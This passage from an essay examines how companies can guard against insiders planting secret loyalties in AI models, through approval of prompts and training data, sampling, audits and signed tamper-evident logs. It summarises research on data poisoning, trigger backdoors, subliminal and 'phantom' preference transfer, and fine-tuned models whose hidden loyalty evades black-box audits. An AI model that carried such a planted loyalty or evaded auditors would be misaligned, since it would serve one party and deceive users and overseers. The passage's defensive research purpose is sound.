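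What approvers should read depends on how the document is used in training. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and writes it mainly for people. Someone has to turn it into training examples and scoring instructions, and a harmful change could enter at that step without any change to the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution is written mainly for Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, and Anthropic uses it directly in training. Its exact wording may therefore have more influence. Approvers at either company would need to see the training material as well as the document.

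### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Outsiders can easily see finished versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. A public OpenAI repository holds the text and an archive of released versions going back to February 2025. Its release notes describe revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The newest version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

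The archive lets outsiders do some of an approver's work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, reviewed the October revision by comparing it with the previous version. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement mentions expanded guidance on controlling side effects (unintended consequences of a model's actions). The OpenAI changelog quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the company also moved this principle from "root" level to "user" level. Users and developers can't override root rules, but a user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do. An approver should still notice this kind of edit, because changing one label alters who can override a rule.

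Mowshowitz also objected to how OpenAI classified some deletions. The company said it was retiring style guidance, but it had cut back passages, once whole sections, that told the model to love humanity and be curious. He does not consider loving humanity a matter of style. Whoever is right, an approver who relied on OpenAI's summary might never have known about the disagreement.

An October 2025 copy of the public repository's page showed only three commits, or saved sets of changes, since the repository opened that February. Outsiders can therefore compare finished versions, but they can't see who proposed a sentence, who objected or what an earlier draft contained. OpenAI doesn't say how many people approve the final text, how they settle disagreements or whether the chief executive can overrule them.

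OpenAI also keeps some instructions private. In January 2026, it announced that it had changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality system prompt to make the model more conversational. The release note describes the intended effect but does not quote the new wording, so outsiders could not compare the two versions.

Askell and colleagues state that Anthropic published its January 2026 constitution under a licence that lets anyone copy it without permission. Outsiders can therefore keep copies and compare them with later versions. Mor and colleagues note that the document covers Claude's "mainline, general-purpose models", which leaves open what governs specialised ones. Anthropic also logs its published prompts, but *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* identified a gap similar to OpenAI's over who approves changes.

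Both companies publish voluntarily. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that publishing a complete specification means little unless the company commits to continuing, because it could later keep the real one secret without breaking a promise. The objection also applies to models used only inside a company. A public chatbot might follow an admirable specification while a more capable model, used for the company's research or lobbying, follows one that favours the company. Approvers should therefore have authority over internal models too.

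There is also little outside guidance to hold the companies to. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found in November 2026 that little independent advice existed on writing these documents, and proposed some.

### Few writers and many readers

In October 2025, Banerjee recommended keeping system prompts in a protected branch with a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people who must approve changes to each file. He would let at least the alignment team (staff who work on making models behave as intended) and the red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) read the prompt and its change history. For a specification or constitution, he would let only the alignment team edit the text, require "intense multi-party authorization" for each edit, and let many employees read it.

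Having many colleagues read the document works well against plainly worded instructions to serve one person, because each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will ask about them. It works poorly against coded text, which every reader may overlook, and it does nothing if colleagues read a clean copy while the training software uses a different version.

The restriction on write access is harder to defend. It keeps out most employees who might tamper with the text, but it gives great influence to the few who can still edit it. Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controlled the top level of rules in such a system could direct it toward any objective. An alignment team with sole write access would be in roughly that position. A chief executive might also find it easier to pressure or replace a team of six than to win over dozens of contributors across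 the company.

Banerjee's requirement for several approvals answers part of this objection, but only if some approvers come from outside the team. Otherwise six colleagues with the same manager would be approving one another's work. OpenAI lets any employee propose an edit, which suggests that a company need not restrict drafting. It could let everyone read the specification and propose changes, but let no individual, including members of the alignment team, write directly to the protected branch. The software would merge an edit only after both the alignment team and the rest of the quorum had approved it.

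## Reviewing training data and fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning data is mostly text, so a company can keep it in a protected repository and show approvers what has changed since the last version. But approvers can learn much less from that comparison than from the same comparison for a prompt. Larkfield's approvers could read one new sentence in a prompt and ask whom it would help. If Larkfield wanted to fine-tune its chatbot on 60,000 new conversations, an approver who spent a minute on each would need 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks.

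A line-by-line comparison of the old and new data may also mark every line as new. Companies often have a model write training examples, and if an engineer edits the instructions for generating 60,000 conversations and runs the model again, all of the conversations will be different. Approvers can't tell from the comparison whether the engineer fixed a typo or changed the purpose of the data.

Approvers who read every conversation in the training data would still have to guess how the model will behave. A prompt states what the model should do, whereas a training example shifts the weights slightly, and the model's behaviour depends on all the shifts together. For some kinds of data, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), people who noticed an odd behaviour and traced it to the right examples might still not understand what connects the two. Approvers have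 the harder task of predicting, from the examples, behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

### What approvers should sign

Approvers therefore need evidence beyond the text. For each run, they should sign a manifest, a single file listing everything that goes into the training.

| Entry | What it contains | What an approver should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Data files | The name, size and hash of every file | Does the list cover everything the training software will read? |
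| Origins | Who or what produced each file, and when | Did anyone with an interest in the result write or choose it? |
| Filters | The version of each filter and how many examples it removed | Why did it remove more, or fewer, than last time? |
| Training settings | The starting checkpoint, the training method, the number of passes through the data, any system prompt used in training | Which settings differ from the last run, and why? |
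| Rewards | Each score and its weight in the total, plus the version and instructions of any model that grades answers | What unwanted behaviour would also earn a high score? |
| Intended effect | What should change, what should stay the same, and the tests for both | Would these tests reveal a model that had begun to favour someone? |

The training software should reject any file whose hash isn't on the signed manifest. Otherwise, someone could add an unreviewed file just before the run, after the approvers had checked the list.

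The details to record about data's origin depend on the type of data. Banerjee and Aarne would record a stable web address and a time for text from the internet, and the name of the model that generated each synthetic example. They would be more suspicious of data from outside suppliers, who they think still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) singles out data generated midway through training, because someone with access to the half-trained model might be able to tailor innocent-looking examples to it. The company should trace and vet the source of such data before adding it.

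Reviewing the rewards matters most when a company trains a model by scoring the model's own answers, because those answers don't exist until the run begins and approvers can't inspect them beforehand. They can, however, examine the reward signals, and they should examine them together, because the thumbs-up signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic had looked harmless on its own.

A vague statement of intended effect, such as "better answers", is useless to an approver. Larkfield could instead write "shorter replies to billing questions, with no change to replies about politics, public figures or Larkfield itself". The manifest would name the tests for each part of the statement, including the 800 questions about Ferris and other executives. Approvers sign once to permit the run and again, after seeing the results, to accept the checkpoint it produces.

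### Guarding the data and the filters

Someone could still alter the files between approval and training. Besides requiring several people to approve every dataset edit, Banerjee and Aarne would keep the data in write-once storage, where staff can add a new version but can't change or erase an old one. The company would also keep copies in different places and recompute their hashes at intervals. An attacker would then have to change every copy and the signed manifest.

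Raw data usually goes through many steps before training. Programs deduplicate, translate, shorten and reformat it, and any of them could also insert something. Banerjee and Aarne would log each transformation so that investigators who later find bad data can tell which step introduced it. If the log includes hashes of the data before and after each step, a second person can also rerun a simple program and check that it gives the same output.

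Filters also need protection. The people who supply data should not know how the filters work, and every approved update to a filter should leave a tamper-proof record. Some filters are trained models, and an attacker could corrupt their training data, so that data needs a signed manifest too.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest using canary testing to check whether a filter still works. Staff plant samples they know to be malicious and see whether the filter catches them. They need to plant enough samples to detect a drop in accuracy. If Larkfield planted 200 samples and the filter's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99%, as in the earlier calculation, the average number missed would rise from 0.2 to 2, which is too small a difference to rely on. With 5,000 samples, it would rise from 5 to 50, a clear difference. The training software should then use the planted samples' hashes to delete them all, including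 any the filter missed. A filter that passes this test can still miss kinds of malicious data that nobody thought to plant.

It is harder to prove that a run used the approved files. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with until training ends. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights, settings and data for each step, but expect storage to become a serious bottleneck. An auditor can't settle the question by repeating the run, because training usually gives slightly different weights each time, so a small discrepancy could be tampering or noise. A company could settle for logging the hash of each batch of data as the software reads it, saving checkpoints at intervals, and having someone outside the team rerun one randomly chosen stretch and seek an explanation for any large discrepancy.

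### How many examples to read

Approvers can't read everything, but they can read a random sample. Suppose a share p of the examples is harmful. A single random draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one harmful example is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, approvers need a sample of about 3/p.

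| Share of harmful examples | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | More than 99.99% | 23 |
| 3.125% | 95.8% | 95 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.025% (250 in a million) | 2.5% | About 12,000 |

An approver may draw a harmful example and fail to recognise it. An approver who recognises only half of the harmful examples has to read a sample twice as large, which means about 190 examples instead of 95 when 3.125% of the data is harmful. If harmful examples look exactly like harmless ones, no sample is large enough.

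By the same formula, an approver who reads 300 of Larkfield's 60,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are recognisably harmful. That still allows for almost 600 such conversations.

The sample must also be random, and the data's author must not control it. Software should pick it after the company has frozen the files, because an author who knew which examples approvers would see could keep those clean. Approvers should sample each source separately as well as the whole set. If one contractor supplied 500 harmful conversations in a set of 100,000, a random sample of 100 from the whole set would miss them all about 61% of the time, but approvers who opened that contractor's file would see them at once.

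### A loyal model that auditors failed to catch

A company could also have an AI model scan all the data, or question the finished model. Lamerton and Roger tested both methods in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that had 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each version learned to encourage users to commit extreme, harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already seemed inclined that way.

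The loyalty was selective. All three models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user had no extreme intentions and at most 1% when the beneficiary was a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. They used five black-box techniques, in which the auditors saw only what the model wrote. The auditors asked about a loyalty directly, wrote the opening words of the model's answer, did the same in what looked like a private scratchpad, had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, or let it write the user's side of the conversation. They wrote the prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the model's answers.

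| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, and when this loyalty activates | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, and which politician it serves | 17% |
| 5 | All of the above | Not comparable, because little remained to discover |

At level 3 the auditors knew what kind of user to imitate and still found nothing, so knowing the beneficiary's name helped more than knowing the trigger. The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, and most other combinations at level 4 scored lower.

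These percentages come from small tests. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level, so 17% means 5 answers. The rule of 3/p also works in reverse, so zero successes in 30 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Pooling all five techniques gives 150 tries and an upper limit of about 2%, or somewhat more because the auditors sampled each prompt three times.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts as it goes. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had full information. Even then, the results were hard to interpret. The smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the same model before fine-tuning gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, apparently because extreme prompts drew extreme replies. An auditor needs to run the same questions on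 an unmodified model and with other politicians' names before drawing conclusions.

The training data revealed more than the models did. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, and the models acquired the loyalty in all three cases. For each mixture, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from 1 (fine) to 5 (very concerning), without telling it what to look for.

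| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, and conclude that monitoring identifies harmful data reliably. The counts are too small to show reliability, because with one success in three, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%.

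The percentages also measure how many alarms were genuine, not how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. If 12.5% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 or 13 of them, and the monitor gave 5 the top rating. At 3.125%, the sample should contain about three, and the monitor gave one the top rating. It probably missed more than half. Two false alarms in every 100 conversations would also leave reviewers with 2,000 to read in a dataset of 100,000.

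This case was also easy for a monitor, because the harmful conversations openly encouraged violence. If a model were instead trained to be loyal to one company and recommend its products slightly too often, the training data would look much more ordinary.

In the same setup, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase worked perfectly after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations. If more elaborate loyalties generally need more data, an attacker who wants one has to get more data past reviewers.

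### When the text looks innocent or is too rare to find

Simple backdoors need very little data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the 250-document experiment behind the earlier filter calculation. They trained 72 models from scratch, the smallest with 600 million weights. In every size, the 250 documents made the model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase, although 100 documents were not enough. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the clean text did not protect them. (The paper puts the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens, which raises the totals in that calculation by almost half but leaves the tenfold ratio unchanged.)

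For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents were of similar length, an approver would have to sample nearly 1.9 million documents at random for a 95% chance of seeing one of the malicious ones. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of malicious examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An approver should therefore ask how many suspicious examples remain, even if they are a tiny percentage of the data.

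A company's later training might undo such a backdoor. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened it, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the safety training that companies give a finished model.

Sampling can't catch harmful examples when nothing in them looks harmful. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. A model instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers. The researchers deleted anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on what remained. The copy sometimes began to prefer cats, though an approver who read every list would have seen only numbers.

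Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model, fine-tuned on numbers from a model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before fine-tuning.

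The same numbers could be harmless or potent depending on the training method, so approvers should sign the settings along with the data. A tester who leaves out the prompt used in training could miss almost the whole effect, so the finished model needs testing both with that prompt and with the one users will get. These findings are reassuring about the danger, but it is unclear how widely they apply, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service trains models.

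Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got a similar effect with more realistic data, made up of everyday questions with short, correct-looking answers. The dataset appeared only to teach a model to be concise, but models fine-tuned on it came to favour a hidden target. Depending on the version, the target was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Unlike the number lists, this data worked between models from different companies. Answers written by Google's Gemma changed the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

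The researchers tried 11 defences that work on the data, some of them far stronger than a real company could manage. In one, they told another model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, then had it remove anything suspicious. In another, a model rewrote every answer in the dataset.

| Defence applied to the pro-UK data | How often GPT-4.1 then named the UK as a favourite |
|---|---|
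| Delete a random 10% of examples | 50% |
| Remove examples flagged by a fully informed model | 56% |
| Rewrite every answer | 44% |

Models fine-tuned on clean data scored close to zero. The filters that Draganov and colleagues examined in most detail flagged less than 6% of the harmful examples, about the same as the share of clean examples they flagged by mistake. Some defences helped in particular cases. Rewriting cut one model's preference for Reagan from 78% to 24%, and a filter trained on actual harmful samples stopped the Stalin version. But no defence worked every time, and a real company wouldn't know which target to train its filter on.

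Human readers may not spot a pattern either. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but the researchers did not formally test whether other people could find one.

The experiment has two limits that matter to a company's approvers. First, the models acquired a preference, which is very different from secretly acting for someone. Second, in most of the tests, every example came from the biased source. When Draganov and colleagues added clean data, success depended on the harmful share of the total and hardly at all on the number of harmful examples. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors.

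That difference suggests that approvers should limit how much of a dataset may come from any one person, supplier or model. The limit would dilute the kind of influence described in *Phantom Transfer*, but it would not help against 250 documents containing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne recommend special care with data that a model generates for its own training, on the grounds that subliminal learning needs two models with the same ancestor. But the influence in *Phantom Transfer* passed between unrelated models, so the limit should cover all synthetic data.

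Approvers can also find out what a source contributes by training a model without it. If Larkfield buys conversations from three suppliers, it can fine-tune four small models, one on everything and three that each omit one supplier, and ask them all the same questions about people, companies and governments. An unexplained difference between the first model's answers and another's would point to the supplier omitted from the other. The method could miss effects that appear only in large models, and in *Phantom Transfer* the larger versions of Gemma were more susceptible.

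Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting subliminal data, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists several attempts from this year, including methods that use a model's internal activity to find the tainted part of an otherwise harmless dataset. It also describes a way to combine several datasets for the same task so that a trait in a minority of them does not show in the answers, although a model trained on any one of the affected datasets would still learn it. Another approach is to request the unwanted behaviour openly during training, so that the model treats it as a response to the request rather than a habit. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that the success of this approach can depend on how precisely the request names the trait, and approvers cannot name a loyalty precisely if they don't know whom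 it serves.

### What a look inside the model adds

Unlike most outside auditors, a company's own approvers can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Banerjee and Aarne say this white-box inspection can often detect backdoors that questioning the model misses. They consider black-box tests, which use only the model's answers, inadequate. Lamerton and Roger recommend white-box inspection for their loyal models but did not try it.

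The largest comparison so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then examined each model with different sets of tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour was right.

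The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tool.

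Part of the problem was the investigator, a small model that often ignored useful evidence or followed false leads. In one group, it detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a white-box tool that sorts a model's internal activity into themes. The tool identified the themes of regulation and government, and the investigator then asked the right questions. A more capable investigator, human or AI, might get more from the same tools. But two black-box tools found that bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

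*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method and the way researchers generate the data affect how easily a planted behaviour can be read from a model's internals. A white-box tool that detects planted behaviours in a laboratory's test models may therefore miss one planted by an attacker, so approvers should not treat a clean result as clearance.

White-box inspection is probably most useful for comparing the checkpoints from before and after the run, since approvers have both and can look for what changed inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent did this and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that only questioned the model. Approvers could check the result against the manifest. If the manifest describes a run about billing questions but the comparison points to Tom Ferris, they should refuse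 the checkpoint until someone explains the mismatch.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the run a risk rating. The researchers designed it to catch customers who misuse a company's fine-tuning service, but a company could also use it to check its own staff's fine-tuning runs. The rating should inform the approvers' decision but not count as an approval.

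### Whether defenders have the advantage

Despite so many failed defences, Banerjee does not think an insider would always win. He argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful aims that a model develops by accident, and gives five reasons, though he does not claim that the defence is easy.

His most practical reason is that few people are worth testing for. He counts about 25 high-priority beneficiaries, mainly senior officials in powerful or hostile states and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to the training systems brings the number to between 500 and 2,000. Lamerton and Roger's results partly support him, since auditors began to succeed only when they knew the beneficiary's name. If each question had a 5 in 30 chance of drawing out a real admission, 17 questions per name would give a 95% chance of at least one, so testing 25 names would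 take only 425 questions.

The techniques worked much less often on the models trained on diluted data. The best one worked once in 30 tries, and most never worked. Models under pressure also falsely admit to loyalties. About a third of the apparent admissions that an AI judge flagged in the study were false. Testing a list of names takes so little work that every company should do it, but a model that admits nothing may still be loyal to someone on the list.

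Banerjee also thinks defenders may be able to copy an attacker's method, study the marks it leaves and look for those marks elsewhere. He calls this a weak claim, and *The Model Organism Lottery* gives a reason to treat it as weak, because small differences in training can change what is visible inside a model.

Third, he expects that someone who wants to plant a loyalty will have AI systems do the technical work and will have to instruct them in plain language. The company can monitor those messages, which are easier to understand than a model's internals. This should work well against an engineer but less well against an executive who can exempt his own conversations or choose who reads the logs, so the monitoring has to cover executives and report to someone they don't control.

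Different companies' models are also unlikely to serve the same person, so a government could have them check one another's work, but a rare trigger might never come up during these checks. The method also needs competing models of similar ability, and Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will get far ahead.

Finally, a company that finds out who planted a loyalty in a model can remove that person and train the model again. An accidental flaw has no culprit to remove, and might return in the next run for the same reasons. Tracing a loyalty to a person requires good records of who supplied the data. If that person is the chief executive, someone must also have the power to remove him.

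Forethought reaches a similar view about records in what it calls a rough research note. It expects defenders to have a strong advantage if a company prevents anyone from swapping the model in service, audits the trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Without that record, it expects the other two measures to eventually be insufficient. In January 2026, it suspected that leading companies only did the audits. It also guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. That guess looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties after Lamerton and Roger's experiment that May.

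Complete records also let a company re-examine old runs when better tests are developed, provided it keeps both the manifests and the data behind them. For example, the first methods for finding subliminal data appeared after many of today's models had finished training, so a company can apply them to those models' data only if it kept the files.

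## Signing the change log and checking which model is running

Records of prompt edits, training manifests and approvals are good evidence only if nobody can change them without being detected. In an ordinary database, an administrator can change an entry and its date. The cryptographic methods that already protect websites and software downloads can make such changes detectable.

### What a signature proves

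Each approver has two linked keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret, and the company publishes the public key. When she approves a change, her software computes the hash of the log entry and uses her private key to turn it into a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the entry. If somebody later changes even one character of the entry, the check fails, and only the holder of the private key can sign the new version.

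The reviewer's signed log entry should contain the hash of the exact text or files under review, her decision, and her reason. If she signed only the word "approved", someone could attach her signature to a different change.

A signature shows which key signed, but people still need a reliable way to know whose key it is. The programmer Simon Josefsson made this point in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a January 2026 discussion of signing tools. Distributing public keys has long been a problem for PGP, an older system, and Josefsson (2026) suggested that its newer competitors had given up on solving it. Inside a company, an administrator who controls the list of approvers' keys could put his own key beside someone else's name. Changes to that list therefore belong in the fundamental tier, and the outside approvers should keep copies of the list.

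Approvers should also keep their private keys on small hardware devices they carry, because the company's technicians can get into a company laptop. Even then, an approver can sign the wrong thing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the software the signers used, so the signers saw a routine transfer on screen but authorised a different one. An approver can guard against this by computing the hash of the text on a second, separately managed machine before signing.

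### Keys that need several holders

A threshold signature gives the software that deploys a model a simple way to check whether a quorum has approved it. The company divides a single private key into shares, and a set number of holders must take part to produce a valid signature.

Two of three holders can control a secret that none of them knows, as a line on a graph can illustrate. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and the line rises by 4 with each step to the right. The holders receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses at 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. In a threshold signature, the holders sign without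 ever revealing the secret to each other. Each computes part of the signature, and software combines the parts.

A threshold signature looks like one ordinary signature, so it doesn't show which key holders took part. A company should collect individual signatures in its log, where names matter, and use the threshold signature to authorize the final release. It also has to divide the key to match its quorum. If two employees and one outsider each held a share of a two-of-three key, the employees could release a model without the outsider. For fundamental changes, the loading software should require signatures from two release keys, one that needs three of four employees and one that needs two of three outsiders.

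### Linking the entries together

Signatures protect each entry but don't stop someone from deleting one. To prevent that, each entry can include the hash of the one before it. If an administrator rewrites entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash too, so the administrator has to redo every later entry. If approvers sign the whole entry, including the previous entry's hash, the administrator also needs all the later approvers to sign again.

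Checking a long chain is slow because a reader may have to follow it through every entry. A Merkle tree is much quicker to check. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one hash remains, called the root.

Here is a tree for a log with four entries. Instead of a real hash function, it uses a toy rule that multiplies the left number by 7 and the right number by 3, adds the results and keeps the last two digits.

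```
                    root 10
                 /           \
             45                 65
           /    \             /    \
         17      42         63       8
      entry 1  entry 2   entry 3  entry 4
```

Entries 1 and 2 have the hashes 17 and 42. Since 7 × 17 + 3 × 42 = 245, their pair gets the hash 45. Entries 3 and 4 have the hashes 63 and 8. Since 7 × 63 + 3 × 8 = 465, their pair gets the hash 65. Combining the pairs gives 7 × 45 + 3 × 65 = 510, so the root is 10. If someone edits entry 3 and its hash becomes 64, the hash of its pair changes to 72 and the root changes to 31.

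Suppose an approver has entry 3 and knows that the root is 10. To prove that her entry is in the log, the company sends her two numbers, 8 and 45. She combines 63 with 8 to get 65, then 45 with 65 to get 10, which matches the root. She doesn't need to see the other three entries, which may be confidential.

Anyone could find a second entry with the same hash under the toy rule by trying a few numbers. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256, whose outputs can be 78 digits long.

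Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added only at the end.

### Why someone outside must hold the root

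None of this stops a company that controls every copy of its log from altering it. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive, Tom Ferris, wants to hide the two refusals of the sentence that favoured his press office. On the evening of day 5, before anyone adds another entry, an administrator could delete the refusals and compute a new root within seconds, and the shortened log would still be consistent.

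If an auditor outside Larkfield already holds the root from that afternoon, the auditor can detect the deletion, because Larkfield can't produce a consistency proof between that root and the new log. The auditor doesn't need to read the log to do this, so Larkfield can send out its roots without revealing its prompts.

Larkfield has to send the root outside the company quickly, because an entry that someone adds and deletes between two deliveries leaves no trace. It could send a new root after every entry. It could also give each approver a signed receipt immediately, so that someone who refused a change can later prove that she did. A missed delivery should raise an alarm. Otherwise Ferris could hide a change by ordering the deliveries to stop.

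Several outsiders should hold the root and compare what they receive. Otherwise, Larkfield could keep two logs, showing one to the auditor and the other to its board. One way to prevent this is to publish the root where everyone sees the same copy. Starting in 1995, a company that grew out of work by cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta printed a hash each week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times. Anyone trying to change the record unnoticed would have had to replace newspapers in libraries around the world.

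### Publishing a hash now and the text later

A company can also use a hash to commit to a text it isn't ready to reveal. If Larkfield writes a confidential system prompt for a government ministry, it can publish the prompt's hash on the day it takes effect. When it releases the text two years later, anyone can hash it and confirm that Larkfield hasn't changed a word.

A hash alone can reveal a short or predictable text. If outsiders suspect that the prompt is one of a thousand likely versions, they can hash each one and look for a match. Larkfield should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveal the number along with the text.

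The company could still cheat by committing to several prompts and later revealing only the most flattering one. Numbering the commitments and setting a date for revealing each one would expose any that the company withheld. The outside approvers should also hold the text and the random number from the start, because a company that loses the random number, or claims to, can't prove which prompt the hash was made from.

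### Public logs that already work

Website security is the largest working example. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real google.com, and several hundred organisations can issue certificates. In 2011, intruders broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates unless they come with signed evidence that the issuer submitted them to such logs.

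The logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested, but don't check whether a certificate is legitimate. In 2015, Google found one for google.com that staff at the security company Symantec had created without permission during internal testing. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible. The log helped because Google was watching it and knew which certificates should be there.

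Sigstore, a free service for signing software, applies the same idea to AI models. A developer or an automated program proves its identity through an existing login, then receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, so people can still check them after the certificate expires. Developers have no long-lived private key that a thief could steal.

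A rogue insider may still be able to sign a model as the company, and this log only makes the signature visible to anyone who looks. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that monitoring the log means an insider cannot release a model as if the company had signed it, which is a little too strong. Josefsson defended Sigstore's reliance on one central log by saying that independent monitors and witnesses check it, so the protection depends on those checks.

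Signing through a login also creates a problem when the insider runs the company. An executive who can have an approver's password reset could sign in as her and obtain a certificate in her name. Sigstore is a good way to sign finished models, but approvals should therefore use keys that the approvers hold.

### Model signing in 2026

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format as a list of every file in a release and its hash, with one signature covering the whole list. The files can include weights, settings and datasets. A company could add its system prompt to the list, so that the signature ties a particular prompt to a particular model.

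The chip company NVIDIA has used the format to sign all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to bring the format to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

Fewer companies check the signatures when they load a model, though an unchecked signature doesn't keep out an altered model. Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) found that publishers had begun signing in earnest but that enforcement at loading was still manual.

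Users can't check for themselves either. In March 2026, Sharif proposed a chain of signed statements running from the training data to each answer, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Sharif noted that no commercial system signs its answers in a way that ties them to a specific model version. The draft was an individual proposal that the task force had not adopted as a standard.

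### From approval to operation

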